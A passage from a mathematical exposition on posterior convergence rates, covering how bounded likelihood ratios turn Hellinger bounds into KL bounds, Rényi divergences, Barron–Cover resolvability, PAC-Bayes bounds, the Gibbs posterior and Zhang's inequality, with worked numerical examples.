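A limit on the mean alone would not be enough. Take $n=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon_n^2=0.001$, so $n\varepsilon_n^2=10$. Suppose the log-likelihood ratio $\log(p/p_\theta)$ of some member is 30 with probability 1/30,000 and almost zero otherwise. Its mean is just under 0.001, as required, but its second moment is 0.03. At least one of the rare outcomes occurs in about 28% of samples, and the likelihood of this member relative to the truth is then about $e^{-30}$, well below the $e^{-20}$ that the proof needs. For a fixed member, the law of large numbers eventually averages out these rare large values, but here the members near the truth change with $n$, and the rare values can grow at the same time.

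For the numerator, the entropy condition supplies the tests. Distinguishing $P$ from a single distribution $Q$ is easy to analyse: choosing whichever has the higher likelihood gives an error probability of at most

$$\Big(\int\sqrt{pq}\Big)^n=\big(1-\tfrac12h^2(P,Q)\big)^n\le e^{-nh^2(P,Q)/2}.$$

Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé extended this to tests of $P$ against a whole Hellinger ball. Covering the distant part of $\mathcal P_n$ takes at most about $e^{n\varepsilon_n^2}$ balls. At distance $M\varepsilon_n$, each test has an error of at most $e^{-KM^2n\varepsilon_n^2}$, which is small enough to offset the number of balls once $M$ is large. After adding the members outside $\mathcal P_n$, the expected numerator is at most $2e^{-(C+4)n\varepsilon_n^2}$. Dividing by the lower bound on the denominator leaves $2e^{-2n\varepsilon_n^2}$. The exponent stays negative because the 4 in the remaining-mass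 condition exceeds the 2 in the denominator's bound.

### The rate for a model with $d$ parameters

Consider a smooth model with $d$ parameters in a bounded set and a prior density that is bounded above and away from zero. Near the truth, the KL divergence and the second moment are both at most a constant times $\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$. The neighbourhood in the prior-mass condition therefore contains a ball of radius proportional to $\varepsilon_n$, whose prior mass is of order $\varepsilon_n^d$. The condition becomes, up to constants,

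$$d\log\frac1{\varepsilon_n}\le Cn\varepsilon_n^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad\varepsilon_n\approx\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}.$$

For ten parameters and 10,000 observations this is about 0.096, against 0.032 without the logarithm.

The logarithm is a product of the theorem, not of the posterior, and Ghosal and colleagues remove it with a refined version. This version compares the prior mass at distance about $j\varepsilon_n$ with the mass of the small neighbourhood. In $d$ dimensions this ratio is at most a constant times $j^d$ for every $\varepsilon_n$, and a similar local count replaces the entropy condition. For fixed $d$ the rate is then $1/\sqrt n$ in Hellinger distance, or $1/n$ in squared Hellinger distance, which is the same order as the KL risk in the normal example with the wrong variance.

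The theorem is most useful for models whose number of parameters grows with the sample size. Ghosal and colleagues study log-spline densities, whose logarithms are smoothly joined polynomials. For a true density of smoothness $\alpha$, they use about $J=n^{1/(2\alpha+1)}$ coefficients and obtain the rate $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$. The square of this rate is $J/n$, again the number of parameters divided by the sample size.

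### KL divergence in the conditions, Hellinger distance in the conclusion

Schwartz's theorem and the rate theorem both use KL divergence in the condition on the prior, but their conclusions use a weaker measure of distance. This difference comes from the two halves of the proof. The denominator depends on how far the log-likelihood of good members falls below that of the truth, and the average shortfall per observation is the KL divergence. The numerator depends on how reliably tests can detect bad members, which Hellinger distance describes.

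A Hellinger rate carries over to the predictive mixture. Squared Hellinger distance is convex and never exceeds 2, so the squared distance of the mixture from $P$ is at most $M^2\varepsilon_n^2$ plus twice the posterior probability of members further than $M\varepsilon_n$ from $P$. This argument does not work for the posterior-averaged KL risk, because members with high KL risk can make the average large even when they have little posterior probability.

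*Criteria for posterior consistency* (2013) notes that Schwartz's theorem does not establish KL consistency, and strengthens the theorem to do so under further conditions on the model. The simplest extra assumption for turning a Hellinger rate into a KL rate is that the likelihood ratios $p/p_\theta$ are bounded.

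## 1991–1998: How bounded likelihood ratios turn Hellinger bounds into KL bounds

KL divergence can far exceed squared Hellinger distance when some outcomes are much more probable under the truth than under the candidate density. In the 1990s statisticians worked out which limits on the ratio of the true density to the candidate density are enough to turn a Hellinger bound into a KL bound.

### Hellinger distance, Rényi divergence and KL divergence

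Expanding the square in the definition of Hellinger distance gives

$$h^2(P,Q)=\int(\sqrt p-\sqrt q)^2=2-2\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sqrt{q/p}\Big].$$

Squared Hellinger distance therefore depends only on the mean square root of the likelihood ratio $q/p$. Other powers of the ratio lead to the divergences that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. For $0<\eta<1$, the Rényi divergence of order $1-\eta$ is

$$D_{1-\eta}(P,Q)=-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[(q/p)^\eta\big].$$

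At $\eta=1/2$ this equals $-2\log(1-h^2/2)$, which is at least $h^2$. By Jensen's inequality $D_{1-\eta}$ never exceeds KL divergence, and it rises towards KL divergence as $\eta$ falls to zero. For $0<\eta\le1/2$ the order is

$$h^2\le D_{1/2}\le D_{1-\eta}\le\mathrm{KL}.$$

For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means one unit apart, the squared Hellinger distance $h^2$ is 0.235, $D_{1/2}$ is 0.25 and the KL divergence is 0.5. With means six units apart, $h^2$ is 1.98, close to its maximum of 2, while $D_{1/2}$ is 9 and the KL divergence is 18.

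Van Erven and Harremoës show that all Rényi divergences of order strictly between 0 and 1 are equivalent up to constants. For $\eta\le1/2$, $D_{1-\eta}$ is at most $(1-\eta)/\eta$ times $D_{1/2}$. This factor is 99 at $\eta=0.01$ and grows without limit as $\eta$ approaches zero, so the comparison gives no bound on KL divergence.

### Why fractional moments are easier to control

In a correct model, the likelihood ratio $p_\theta/p$ has mean at most 1 under $P$, so by Jensen's inequality its $\eta$-th power also has mean at most 1, with no assumption about tails. For the likelihood ratio of $n$ observations, the mean of the $\eta$-th power is $\exp\{-n\eta D_{1-\eta}(P,P_\theta)\}$. By Markov's inequality, a member of the model far from $P$ is therefore unlikely to have a high likelihood.

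KL divergence is the mean of $\log(p/p_\theta)$, and outcomes missing from the sample can dominate this mean. Suppose an event has probability 0.001 under $P$ and $e^{-10{,}000}$ under $Q$, and the two distributions are otherwise proportional. A sample of 100 observations misses the event about 90% of the time. The KL divergence is 9.99, even though the squared Hellinger distance is only 0.001.

When likelihood ratios are unbounded, the expected KL risk can be infinite even if the expected squared Hellinger distance is small. This happens when the probability of heads for a fair coin is estimated by maximum likelihood, which gives the observed proportion of heads. With probability $2^{-n}$ all the tosses are tails, so the estimate is zero and the KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The expected KL risk is therefore infinite at every sample size, although at $n=100$ an all-tails sample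 is too unlikely to expect in practice. The expected squared Hellinger distance is about $1/(4n)$, or 0.0025 at $n=100$.

A posterior does better here because it spreads its mass over many values. With a uniform prior and 100 tails in a row, the posterior-averaged KL risk is 1.9 nats. The uniform prior limits the risk by spreading the posterior away from zero, and a prior with enough mass very near zero would not limit it in this way.

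### Barron and Cover's bound

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, studied an estimator that chooses from a countable list of densities. Each density $q$ on the list has a description length $L(q)$, and the lengths satisfy $\sum_q e^{-L(q)}\le1$, as code lengths measured in nats must. The estimator minimises the length of a description of $q$ plus the length of a description of the data that uses $q$. Barron and Cover bounded its rate of convergence by a quantity they named the index of resolvability. In the form given in Barron and Cover's (1991) *Correction to “Minimum Complexity Density Estimation”*, it is

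$$R_n(p)=\min_q\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)+\frac{L(q)}n\Big\}.$$

A richer list reduces the divergence but needs longer descriptions.

A version that counts the description length twice has a short proof. Let $\hat p$ minimise $\sum_i\log\{1/q(X_i)\}+2L(q)$, and write $\rho(q)=\mathbb{E}_P\sqrt{q/p}$. For each fixed $q$, the product $\prod_i\sqrt{q(X_i)/p(X_i)}$ has mean $\rho(q)^n$, so the sum

$$S=\sum_q e^{-L(q)}\rho(q)^{-n}\prod_{i=1}^n\sqrt{\frac{q(X_i)}{p(X_i)}}$$

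has mean at most 1. The term belonging to $\hat p$ is no larger than $S$. Taking logarithms and then expectations, and using $\mathbb{E}\log S\le\log\mathbb{E}S\le0$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{1/2}(P,\hat P)\big]\le\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^n\log\frac{p(X_i)}{\hat p(X_i)}+2L(\hat p)\Big]\le\min_q\Big\{\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)+\frac{2L(q)}n\Big\}.$$

The last step holds because $\hat p$ minimises the expression in square brackets. Since $h^2\le D_{1/2}$, the same bound applies to the expected squared Hellinger distance.

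For the fair coin, take a list of 100 equally spaced probabilities of heads, $0.005, 0.015,\dots,0.995$, each with description length $\log100\approx4.6$. After 10,000 tosses the right-hand side is about 0.00097, almost all from the description length.

If $L(q)$ is minus the log of a prior probability $\pi(q)$, then $\hat p$ maximises $\pi(q)\prod_iq(X_i)^{1/2}$, so it is the mode of a tempered posterior with learning rate $\eta=1/2$. Grünwald and van Ommen count Barron and Cover among those who independently introduced the learning rate. Grünwald and Mehta trace the bound behind their results for Gibbs posteriors to Barron and Cover's work.

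The truth need not be on the list, so the inequality also holds for a wrong model. But it has a Hellinger distance on the left and a KL divergence on the right. When the smallest KL divergence is positive, the bound does not imply that $\hat p$ approaches the KL minimiser. Even in a correct model, it does not bound the KL risk of $\hat p$.

### The bounded-ratio lemma

If $p/q\le V$ everywhere, then

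$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le(2+\log V)\,h^2(P,Q).$$

Lucien Birgé and Pascal Massart published a result of this kind in 1998, as did Yuhong Yang and Andrew Barron. Kaji (2026), in *The Hellinger Bounds on the Kullback–Leibler Divergence and the Bernstein Norm*, traces it to a 1983 paper by Birgé.

The proof compares two functions of the ratio $x=p/q$. Let $\varphi(x)=x\log x-x+1$. Because $p/q$ has mean 1 under $Q$,

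$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi(p/q)],\qquad h^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_Q\big[(\sqrt{p/q}-1)^2\big].$$

*Information Recovery from Pairwise Measurements* (2015) uses the inequality $\varphi(x)\le(2+|\log x|)(\sqrt x-1)^2$, which is enough when both $p/q$ and $q/p$ are at most $V$. A bound on $p/q$ alone also suffices, because the term $|\log x|$ is unnecessary for $x\le1$. To check this, put $s=\sqrt x$:

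- For $x\le1$, the difference $2(\sqrt x-1)^2-\varphi(x)$ is zero at $s=1$. Its derivative in $s$ is $4(s-1-s\log s)\le0$, so the difference is non-negative below 1.
- For $x\ge1$, the difference $(2+\log x)(\sqrt x-1)^2-\varphi(x)$ and its first derivative in $s$ are zero at $s=1$. Its second derivative is $6-4/s-2/s^2\ge0$, so the difference is non-negative above 1.

Since $\log x\le\log V$, taking expectations under $Q$ proves the lemma.

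The factor $2+\log V$ is 6.6 for $V=100$ and 15.8 for $V=10^6$, so a crude bound on the ratio loosens the result only a little. The logarithm is unavoidable, however. In the example with the event of probability 0.001, the lemma gives a bound of 9.998, and the actual divergence is 9.992.

Suppose $p/p_\theta\le V$ for every member $p_\theta$ of a correct model. Averaging the lemma over the posterior then bounds the posterior-averaged KL risk by $2+\log V$ times the average squared Hellinger distance. As with the predictive mixture, that average is at most $M^2\varepsilon_n^2$ plus twice the posterior probability of members further than $M\varepsilon_n$ from the truth. The proof of the rate theorem bounds this probability by about $e^{-n\varepsilon_n^2}$, which is at most of order $\varepsilon_n^2$ if $n\varepsilon_n^2\ge\log n$. The Hellinger rate then becomes a KL rate with the same exponent.

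### Unbounded ratios with light tails

Requiring a bound at every outcome is stricter than necessary. Kaji's inequalities isolate the part of KL divergence that Hellinger distance misses. With $T=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(p/q)\,\mathbf 1\{p/q>4\}\big]$,

$$\tfrac13T\le\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le3h^2(P,Q)+T.$$

It follows that KL divergence is at most a constant times $h^2$ throughout a family if and only if $T$ is also at most a constant times $h^2$ there, with a possibly different constant. Any fixed threshold above 1 would work in place of 4.

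Wing Hung Wong and Xiaotong Shen had given a sufficient condition in 1995. For some $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, let

$$M_\lambda^2=\mathbb{E}_P\big[(p/q)^\lambda\,\mathbf 1\{p/q\ge e^{1/\lambda}\}\big]$$

be finite. If $h^2(P,Q)\le\varepsilon^2$ and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, their theorem, which *Multivariate Density Estimation via Adaptive Partitioning (I)* (2014) restates with its constants, gives

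$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)\le\Big[6+\frac{2\log2}{(1-e^{-1})^2}+\frac8\lambda\max\Big\{1,\log\frac{M_\lambda}\varepsilon\Big\}\Big]\varepsilon^2.$$

The first two terms in the brackets add up to about 9.5. With $\lambda=M_\lambda=1$ and $\varepsilon^2=1/10{,}000$, the whole bound is about 0.0046. If $M_\lambda$ stays fixed, a squared Hellinger rate of $1/n$ becomes a KL rate of $(\log n)/n$. If it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the logarithm disappears.

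An example of Kaji's shows that the logarithmic factor is sometimes necessary. Let $P$ be uniform on $(0,1)$, and let $p_\theta$ equal $\theta$ on $(0,\theta]$ and $1+\theta$ on the rest. Then $M_1=1$ for every small $\theta$, but the ratio of KL divergence to $h^2$ is 4.5 at $\theta=0.01$ and 12.8 at $\theta=10^{-6}$, and it keeps growing as $\theta$ falls.

Ghosal and van der Vaart (2007), in *Posterior convergence rates of Dirichlet mixtures at smooth densities*, simplified the theorem by using the moment $\mathbb{E}_P[(p/q)^b]$ for some $b>0$. Letting $b$ go to infinity recovers the bounded-ratio lemma, up to constants. Grünwald and Mehta's later witness condition generalises all these results and also covers wrong models.

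### A bound on the variance in a correct model

Bounded ratios also limit how much the excess loss fluctuates. In a correct model, $L=\log(p/p_\theta)$ has mean $\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)$, and $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-L}]\le1$. Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_P[L]\ge\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-L}-1+L\big].$$

The function $(e^{-u}-1+u)/u^2$ is positive and decreasing in $u$. If $L\le b=\log V$, its value at $L$ is therefore at least its value at $b$, which gives

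$$\mathbb{E}_P[L^2]\le\frac{b^2}{e^{-b}-1+b}\,\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta)\le(2+b)\,\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\theta).$$

The sharper factor is 5.9 for $V=100$ and 14.9 for $V=10^6$. Ghosal and van der Vaart reach a similar conclusion through Hellinger distance, with a factor proportional to $(1+\log V)^2$.

This is the simplest case of the Bernstein condition, and it explains why rates of order $1/n$ are possible. The average excess loss over $n$ observations has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{(2+b)\mathrm{KL}/n}$, which is smaller than the mean when the KL risk exceeds $(2+b)/n$. If the variance did not shrink with the risk, the standard deviation would stay of order $1/\sqrt n$, and members with risks below that level would be hard to distinguish from the best one.

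Like Schwartz's proof, this derivation fails when the model is wrong, because $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-L}]$ can exceed 1 when $L$ is measured against $p_{\theta^*}$. In the earlier example of a fair coin and a model with heads probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the excess loss of one member relative to the other is $\log 4$ or $-\log 4$ with equal probability. This loss is bounded, and its mean, the excess KL risk, is zero, but its second moment is about 1.92. No constant times the excess KL risk can bound that second moment, so bounded ratios alone do not guarantee fast rates under misspecification.

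### Restoring boundedness

Many ordinary models have unbounded likelihood ratios. For normal densities with variance 1 and means 0 and $\theta$, the ratio is $\exp(-\theta x+\theta^2/2)$, which is unbounded in $x$ for every $\theta\ne0$. Kaji shows that a tail condition still holds on every bounded set of $\theta$, so KL divergence is at most a constant times $h^2$ there. KL divergence is 2.1 times $h^2$ when the means are one unit apart and 9.1 times $h^2$ when they are six units apart. No single constant is large enough for all $\theta$, because $h^2$ never exceeds 2 while KL divergence grows like $\theta^2/2$.

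The usual remedy is to restrict the parameters. If the coin model contains only heads probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, the ratio of a fair coin to any member is at most 50, and the lemma's factor is 5.9. For normal models, the ratio is bounded only if the data are bounded too. With means in $[-1,1]$ and observations in $[-5,5]$, the log-ratio is at most 10 before rescaling the truncated densities.

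When the data are unbounded, one can truncate them. Ghosal and van der Vaart describe a method that keeps each observation $x$ with probability $w(x)$, where $w$ is a smooth function that equals 1 on a chosen interval and vanishes far from it. On that interval, the retained observations have a density proportional to the original. This changes the posterior, and Ghosal and van der Vaart found it difficult to say by how much. A KL bound for the retained data also does not cover log-loss on the discarded tails, where KL divergence differs most from Hellinger distance. *Convergence Rates for Mixture-of-Experts* (2011) suggests the less drastic approach of proving the rate on a subset where KL divergence is bounded and separately controlling the probability outside it.

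In 1993, Birgé and Massart avoided the assumption by comparing $p$ with the average $(p+q)/2$. The ratio of $p$ to this average is at most 2, so the lemma gives $\mathrm{KL}(P,(P+Q)/2)\le1.35\,h^2(P,Q)$ for any two distributions. Kaji uses the average to prove a rate for maximum likelihood, again in Hellinger distance. Because the average contains the unknown $p$, it can be used in a proof but not as a forecast.

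### A use of bounded ratios in 2026

In *Learning to Infer*, Li and Yang (2026) train neural networks on simulated datasets to carry out statistical inference. One task is to choose among $K$ candidate models, all of which may be wrong. They construct a network that approximately applies the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts $\frac12\log n$ from a model's log-likelihood for each parameter. They bound the expected KL divergence from $P$ to the selected and fitted distribution.

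Let $\Delta_k$ be the smallest divergence from $P$ to a member of candidate $k$, $d_k$ its number of parameters with maximum $d_{\max}$, and $\tau_k$ the bias of a fast fitting step, which is zero for a correct candidate. On a compact sample space with compact parameter sets, and with a unique interior KL minimiser in each candidate, the bound is

$$\min_k\Big\{\Delta_k+\frac{d_k\log n}{2n}+C\tau_k^2\Big\}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log K+d_{\max}}n}.$$

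If in addition $|\log(p/p_{k,\theta})|$ is bounded for all candidates and parameters, Li and Yang obtain

$$\min_k\Big\{2\Delta_k+\frac{d_k\log n}{n}+C\tau_k^2\Big\}+\frac{C\log n}n.$$

The remainder is smaller because the variance bound applies to $\log(p/p_{k,\theta})$, which compares each member with the truth rather than with $\theta^*$. But the variance is then proportional to the member's whole divergence $\Delta$, including the part that more data cannot reduce. Standard arguments bound a fluctuation of order $\sqrt{\Delta/n}$ by $a\Delta$ plus a constant multiple of $1/(an)$. Applying this to both the selected and the best candidate multiplies the best candidate's divergence in the bound by $(1+a)/(1-a)$, which is 2 at $a=1/3$.

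The second bound is therefore useful mainly when some candidate is nearly correct. At $n=10{,}000$, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $(\log n)/n$ is 0.0009, so the second bound's remainder is smaller by about 0.009. Doubling a divergence of 0.001 adds only 0.001, which is less than that reduction. For the normal model with the wrong variance, whose smallest divergence was 0.807, doubling adds 0.807, which is far more. Both bounds apply to the network that Li and Yang construct, not to one trained on simulated data.

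Bounded ratios between the candidates can give a better result for an estimator that aggregates them. *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation* (2026) considers $M$ fixed densities whose log-ratios to one another are at most $m$ in absolute value, and places no condition on the truth. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimator's KL divergence from the truth is at most

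$$\min_j\mathrm{KL}(P,P_j)+\frac{2\log M+\frac{25}4(e-2)(m+1)\log(1/\delta)}n.$$

The bound now multiplies the smallest divergence by 1, and the remainder is still of order $1/n$. For 100 candidates, $m=5$, $\delta=0.05$ and $n=1{,}000$, the remainder is about 0.09 nats.

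## 1999–2007: The Gibbs posterior and the PAC-Bayes inequality

Most of the theorems so far assume that the distribution $P$ that generates the data either belongs to the model or has a density that is at most a fixed multiple of every member's. An older tradition in machine learning restricts the loss instead and allows any $P$. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed tools for such bounds around 1970, and Leslie Valiant later introduced the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A PAC bound guarantees that with high probability the expected loss on new data is not far above the average loss on the sample. McAllester (1999) added a prior to guarantees of this kind in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*. The prior expresses what the statistician expects, but the guarantee holds even if those expectations are wrong.

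### McAllester's bound for bounded losses

Write $\bar\ell(\theta)$ for the expected loss of $\theta$ under $P$ and $\hat\ell(\theta)$ for its average loss on the sample, and suppose that every loss lies between 0 and 1. For one fixed $\theta$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most $e^{-2ns^2}$ that $\bar\ell(\theta)$ exceeds $\hat\ell(\theta)$ by more than $s$. If there are countably many parameters, allow each one a failure probability of $e^{-t}\pi(\theta)$. These add up to $e^{-t}$, so with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ every $\theta$ satisfies

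$$\bar\ell(\theta)\le\hat\ell(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{\log\{1/\pi(\theta)\}+t}{2n}}.$$

This is no help with a continuous parameter, because each single value has prior probability zero and the bound is infinite. McAllester (1999), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging*, therefore bounded the average loss of a distribution $\rho$ over parameters. With the constants that *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* attributes to him, the following holds with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ for all $\rho$ at once, including any $\rho$ that depends on the data:

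$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[\bar\ell(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}[\hat\ell(\theta)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)+t+\frac52\log n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

If $\rho$ puts all its mass on a single value $\theta$ with positive prior probability, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$ equals $\log\{1/\pi(\theta)\}$, as in the countable case. For $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)=5$ and $n=10{,}000$, the square root is 0.044 at 95% confidence ($t\approx3$). In *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, McAllester (2003) replaced $\frac52\log n+8$ with $\log n+2$, which lowers the square root to 0.031. Apart from the logarithm, both versions shrink as $n^{-1/2}$, so halving either one takes about four times as much data.

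A statistician can compute the right-hand side from the sample, which is an advantage over the rate theorems. But the log-loss meets the assumption, after rescaling, only if all the densities in the model lie between two positive constants.

### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

Which $\rho$ gives the smallest bound? The answer is easiest to see in a version without the square root, which Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, takes from an early preprint by Olivier Catoni. Fix a learning rate $\eta$ before seeing the data, and let the losses lie in an interval of length $C$. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, for all $\rho$,

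$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\bar\ell(\theta)]\le\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat\ell(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta C^2}8+\frac t{\eta n}.$$

Only the first two terms depend on $\rho$. To minimise their sum we need a formula that Kullback knew for finite sets and that Donsker and Varadhan proved in general. For any bounded function $h$ of the parameter,

$$\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big]=\max_\rho\big\{\mathbb{E}_\rho[h(\theta)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)\big\},$$

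and the maximum occurs at the distribution $\pi_h$ with density proportional to $\pi(\theta)e^{h(\theta)}$. For the proof, insert the density of $\pi_h$ into the definition of KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi_h)=\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)-\mathbb{E}_\rho[h(\theta)]+\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{h(\theta)}\big].$$

The left-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only for $\rho=\pi_h$. Rearranging gives the formula.

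Now take $h(\theta)=-\eta n\hat\ell(\theta)$. Then $\pi_h$ is the Gibbs posterior $\pi_\eta$, and dividing by $-\eta n$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\rho\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\rho[\hat\ell(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)}{\eta n}\Big\}=-\frac1{\eta n}\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[e^{-\eta n\hat\ell(\theta)}\big].$$

The Gibbs posterior therefore minimises the average loss plus $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)/(\eta n)$. The proof also shows that using another distribution $\rho$, such as a normal approximation that is easier to compute, raises this sum by exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi_\eta)/(\eta n)$.

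The bound can also be used to choose the learning rate. For $M$ parameters with equal prior probabilities, the KL term is at most $\log M$, and the best choice is $\eta=\sqrt{8(\log M+t)/n}/C$. The average expected loss under the Gibbs posterior is then at most $C\sqrt{(\log M+t)/(2n)}$ above the smallest sample loss. With $M=1{,}000$, $n=10{,}000$ and $C=1$, this margin is 0.022 at 95% confidence, with $\eta=0.089$. McAllester's 2003 paper shows that a Gibbs distribution also minimises his square-root bound when the class is finite, again with a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt n$. Such a posterior is much wider than the ordinary one at $\eta=1$ because of the term $\eta C^2/8$, which does not shrink as $n$ grows if $\eta$ is fixed. This term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the largest variance possible on an interval of length $C$ for every parameter's loss.

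### KL divergence between parameters and between data

The penalty $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$ compares distributions over parameters, while the KL risk compares distributions over data. As the sample grows, the penalty usually rises and the risk usually falls. Suppose the data come from $N(0,1)$, the model is $N(\theta,1)$ and the prior on $\theta$ is $N(0,1)$. Between $n=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, the divergence of the ordinary posterior from the prior rises from about 1.8 to 4.1 nats because the posterior narrows, while the posterior-averaged KL risk falls from about 0.01 to 0.0001. PAC-Bayes bounds can still decrease because they divide $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$ by $n$ or a similar factor, and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)$ grows only like $\frac12\log n$.

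### Zhang's inequality

Zhang (2006), in *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, proved an inequality that needs neither a bounded loss nor a correct model. It replaces the excess KL risk with the annealed risk, a name that comes from statistical mechanics:

$$A_\eta(\theta)=-\frac1\eta\log\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{-\eta L_\theta(X)}\big].$$

The other side of the inequality is the information complexity of $\rho$, which is its average excess loss on the sample plus the KL penalty:

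$$\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL_\theta(X_i)\Big]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)}{\eta n}.$$

In expectation over samples, Zhang's inequality is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\rho}A_\eta(\theta)\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\rho)\big]$$

for any $\rho$, however it depends on the data. The proof has four steps.

1. Fix $\theta$ and let $W_\theta=\exp\{\eta nA_\eta(\theta)-\eta\sum_iL_\theta(X_i)\}$. The observations are independent, so the mean of $\exp\{-\eta\sum_iL_\theta(X_i)\}$ is the $n$-th power of $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\eta L_\theta}]$, which equals $e^{-\eta nA_\eta(\theta)}$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[W_\theta]=1$.
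2. Average over the prior. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the order of the two averages does not matter, and $\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi}W_\theta\big]=1$.
3. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula with $h=\log W_\theta$. For every $\rho$, $\mathbb{E}_\rho[\log W_\theta]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho,\pi)\le\log\mathbb{E}_\pi[W_\theta]$. The left-hand side is $\eta n$ times the difference between the average annealed risk and the information complexity, so
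$$\mathbb{E}\exp\big\{\eta n\big(\mathbb{E}_\rho A_\eta(\theta)-\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\rho)\big)\big\}\le1.$$
4. By Jensen's inequality the exponent has mean at most zero, which is the result in expectation. By Markov's inequality the exponent is below $t$ with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, and then $\mathbb{E}_\rho A_\eta(\theta)\le\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\rho)+t/(\eta n)$.

The third step allows $\rho$ to depend on the data, because the formula holds for all $\rho$ in every sample and its right-hand side does not contain $\rho$. Zhang's version also covers unbounded $h$. The proof does not restrict $P$. If $\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-\eta L_\theta}]$ is infinite, the annealed risk is $-\infty$ and the inequality is true but useless.

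The Gibbs posterior minimises the information complexity in every sample, because subtracting the loss of $\theta^*$ changes the total loss of every parameter by the same amount. It therefore does at least as well as any distribution $q$ chosen before the data arrive. With $R(\theta)$ for the excess KL risk, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IC}_\eta(\pi_\eta)\big]\le\min_q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}[R(\theta)]+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q,\pi)}{\eta n}\Big\}.$$

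Let $q$ be the prior restricted to parameters with $R(\theta)\le\varepsilon^2$. If these have prior probability at least $e^{-Cn\varepsilon^2}$, the right-hand side is at most $(1+C/\eta)\varepsilon^2$. The prior-mass condition is thus enough to control the information complexity, without tests or an entropy condition, and the difficulty is all in the left-hand side.

### Why annealed risk is not yet KL risk

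By Jensen's inequality, the annealed risk is at most the excess KL risk, so an upper bound on the annealed risk does not bound the excess KL risk. In a correct model, $A_\eta(\theta)$ is the Rényi divergence $D_{1-\eta}(P,P_\theta)$. At $\eta=1$ this divergence is zero for every $P_\theta$ whose support lies within that of $P$, because $p_\theta/p$ then has mean 1 under $P$. Zhang's inequality therefore gives no information in a correct model about the ordinary posterior ($\eta=1$).

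A finite variant of Barron's counterexample, also due to Zhang, shows that this is more than a weakness of the proof. The truth is uniform on a very large finite set and has prior probability 1/4. The prior shares the other 3/4 equally among $2^n$ densities, each of which doubles the true probability on a random half of the points and is zero on the rest. In about 63% of samples of size $n$, at least one of these densities has all the observations in the half where it is positive. That density's likelihood is $2^n$ times that of the truth, so at $\eta=1$ its posterior odds against the truth are 3 to 1, however large $n$ is. At $\eta=1/2$ and $n=20$ the odds are 3 to 1,024, and the posterior-averaged annealed risk is small, as the inequality requires. But the wrong density has infinite KL divergence from the truth, so in those 63% of samples the posterior-averaged KL risk is infinite even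 at $\eta=1/2$.

In a misspecified model the annealed risk can even be negative. For the model $N(\theta,1)$ with data from $N(\mu,s^2)$, a short calculation gives

$$A_\eta(\theta)=(1-\eta s^2)\,R(\theta),\qquad R(\theta)=\tfrac12(\theta-\mu)^2.$$

With $s^2=4$ and $\eta=1$, the annealed risk is $-3$ times the excess KL risk, so an upper bound on it gives no upper bound on the excess KL risk. At $\eta=1/8$ the annealed risk is half the excess KL risk, and the inequality becomes a KL bound with an extra factor of 2. Grünwald and Mehta build their theory on the observation that lowering $\eta$ raises the information complexity but also brings the annealed risk closer to the excess KL risk.

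### A thousand densities, one of them true

Suppose a model consists of 1,000 densities with equal prior probabilities, and one of them is the truth. Take $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=1/2$. A distribution with all its mass on the truth has zero excess loss and a KL penalty of $\log1000$, so the Gibbs posterior has information complexity at most

$$\frac{\log1000}{\eta n}=\frac{6.91}{5000}\approx0.0014.$$

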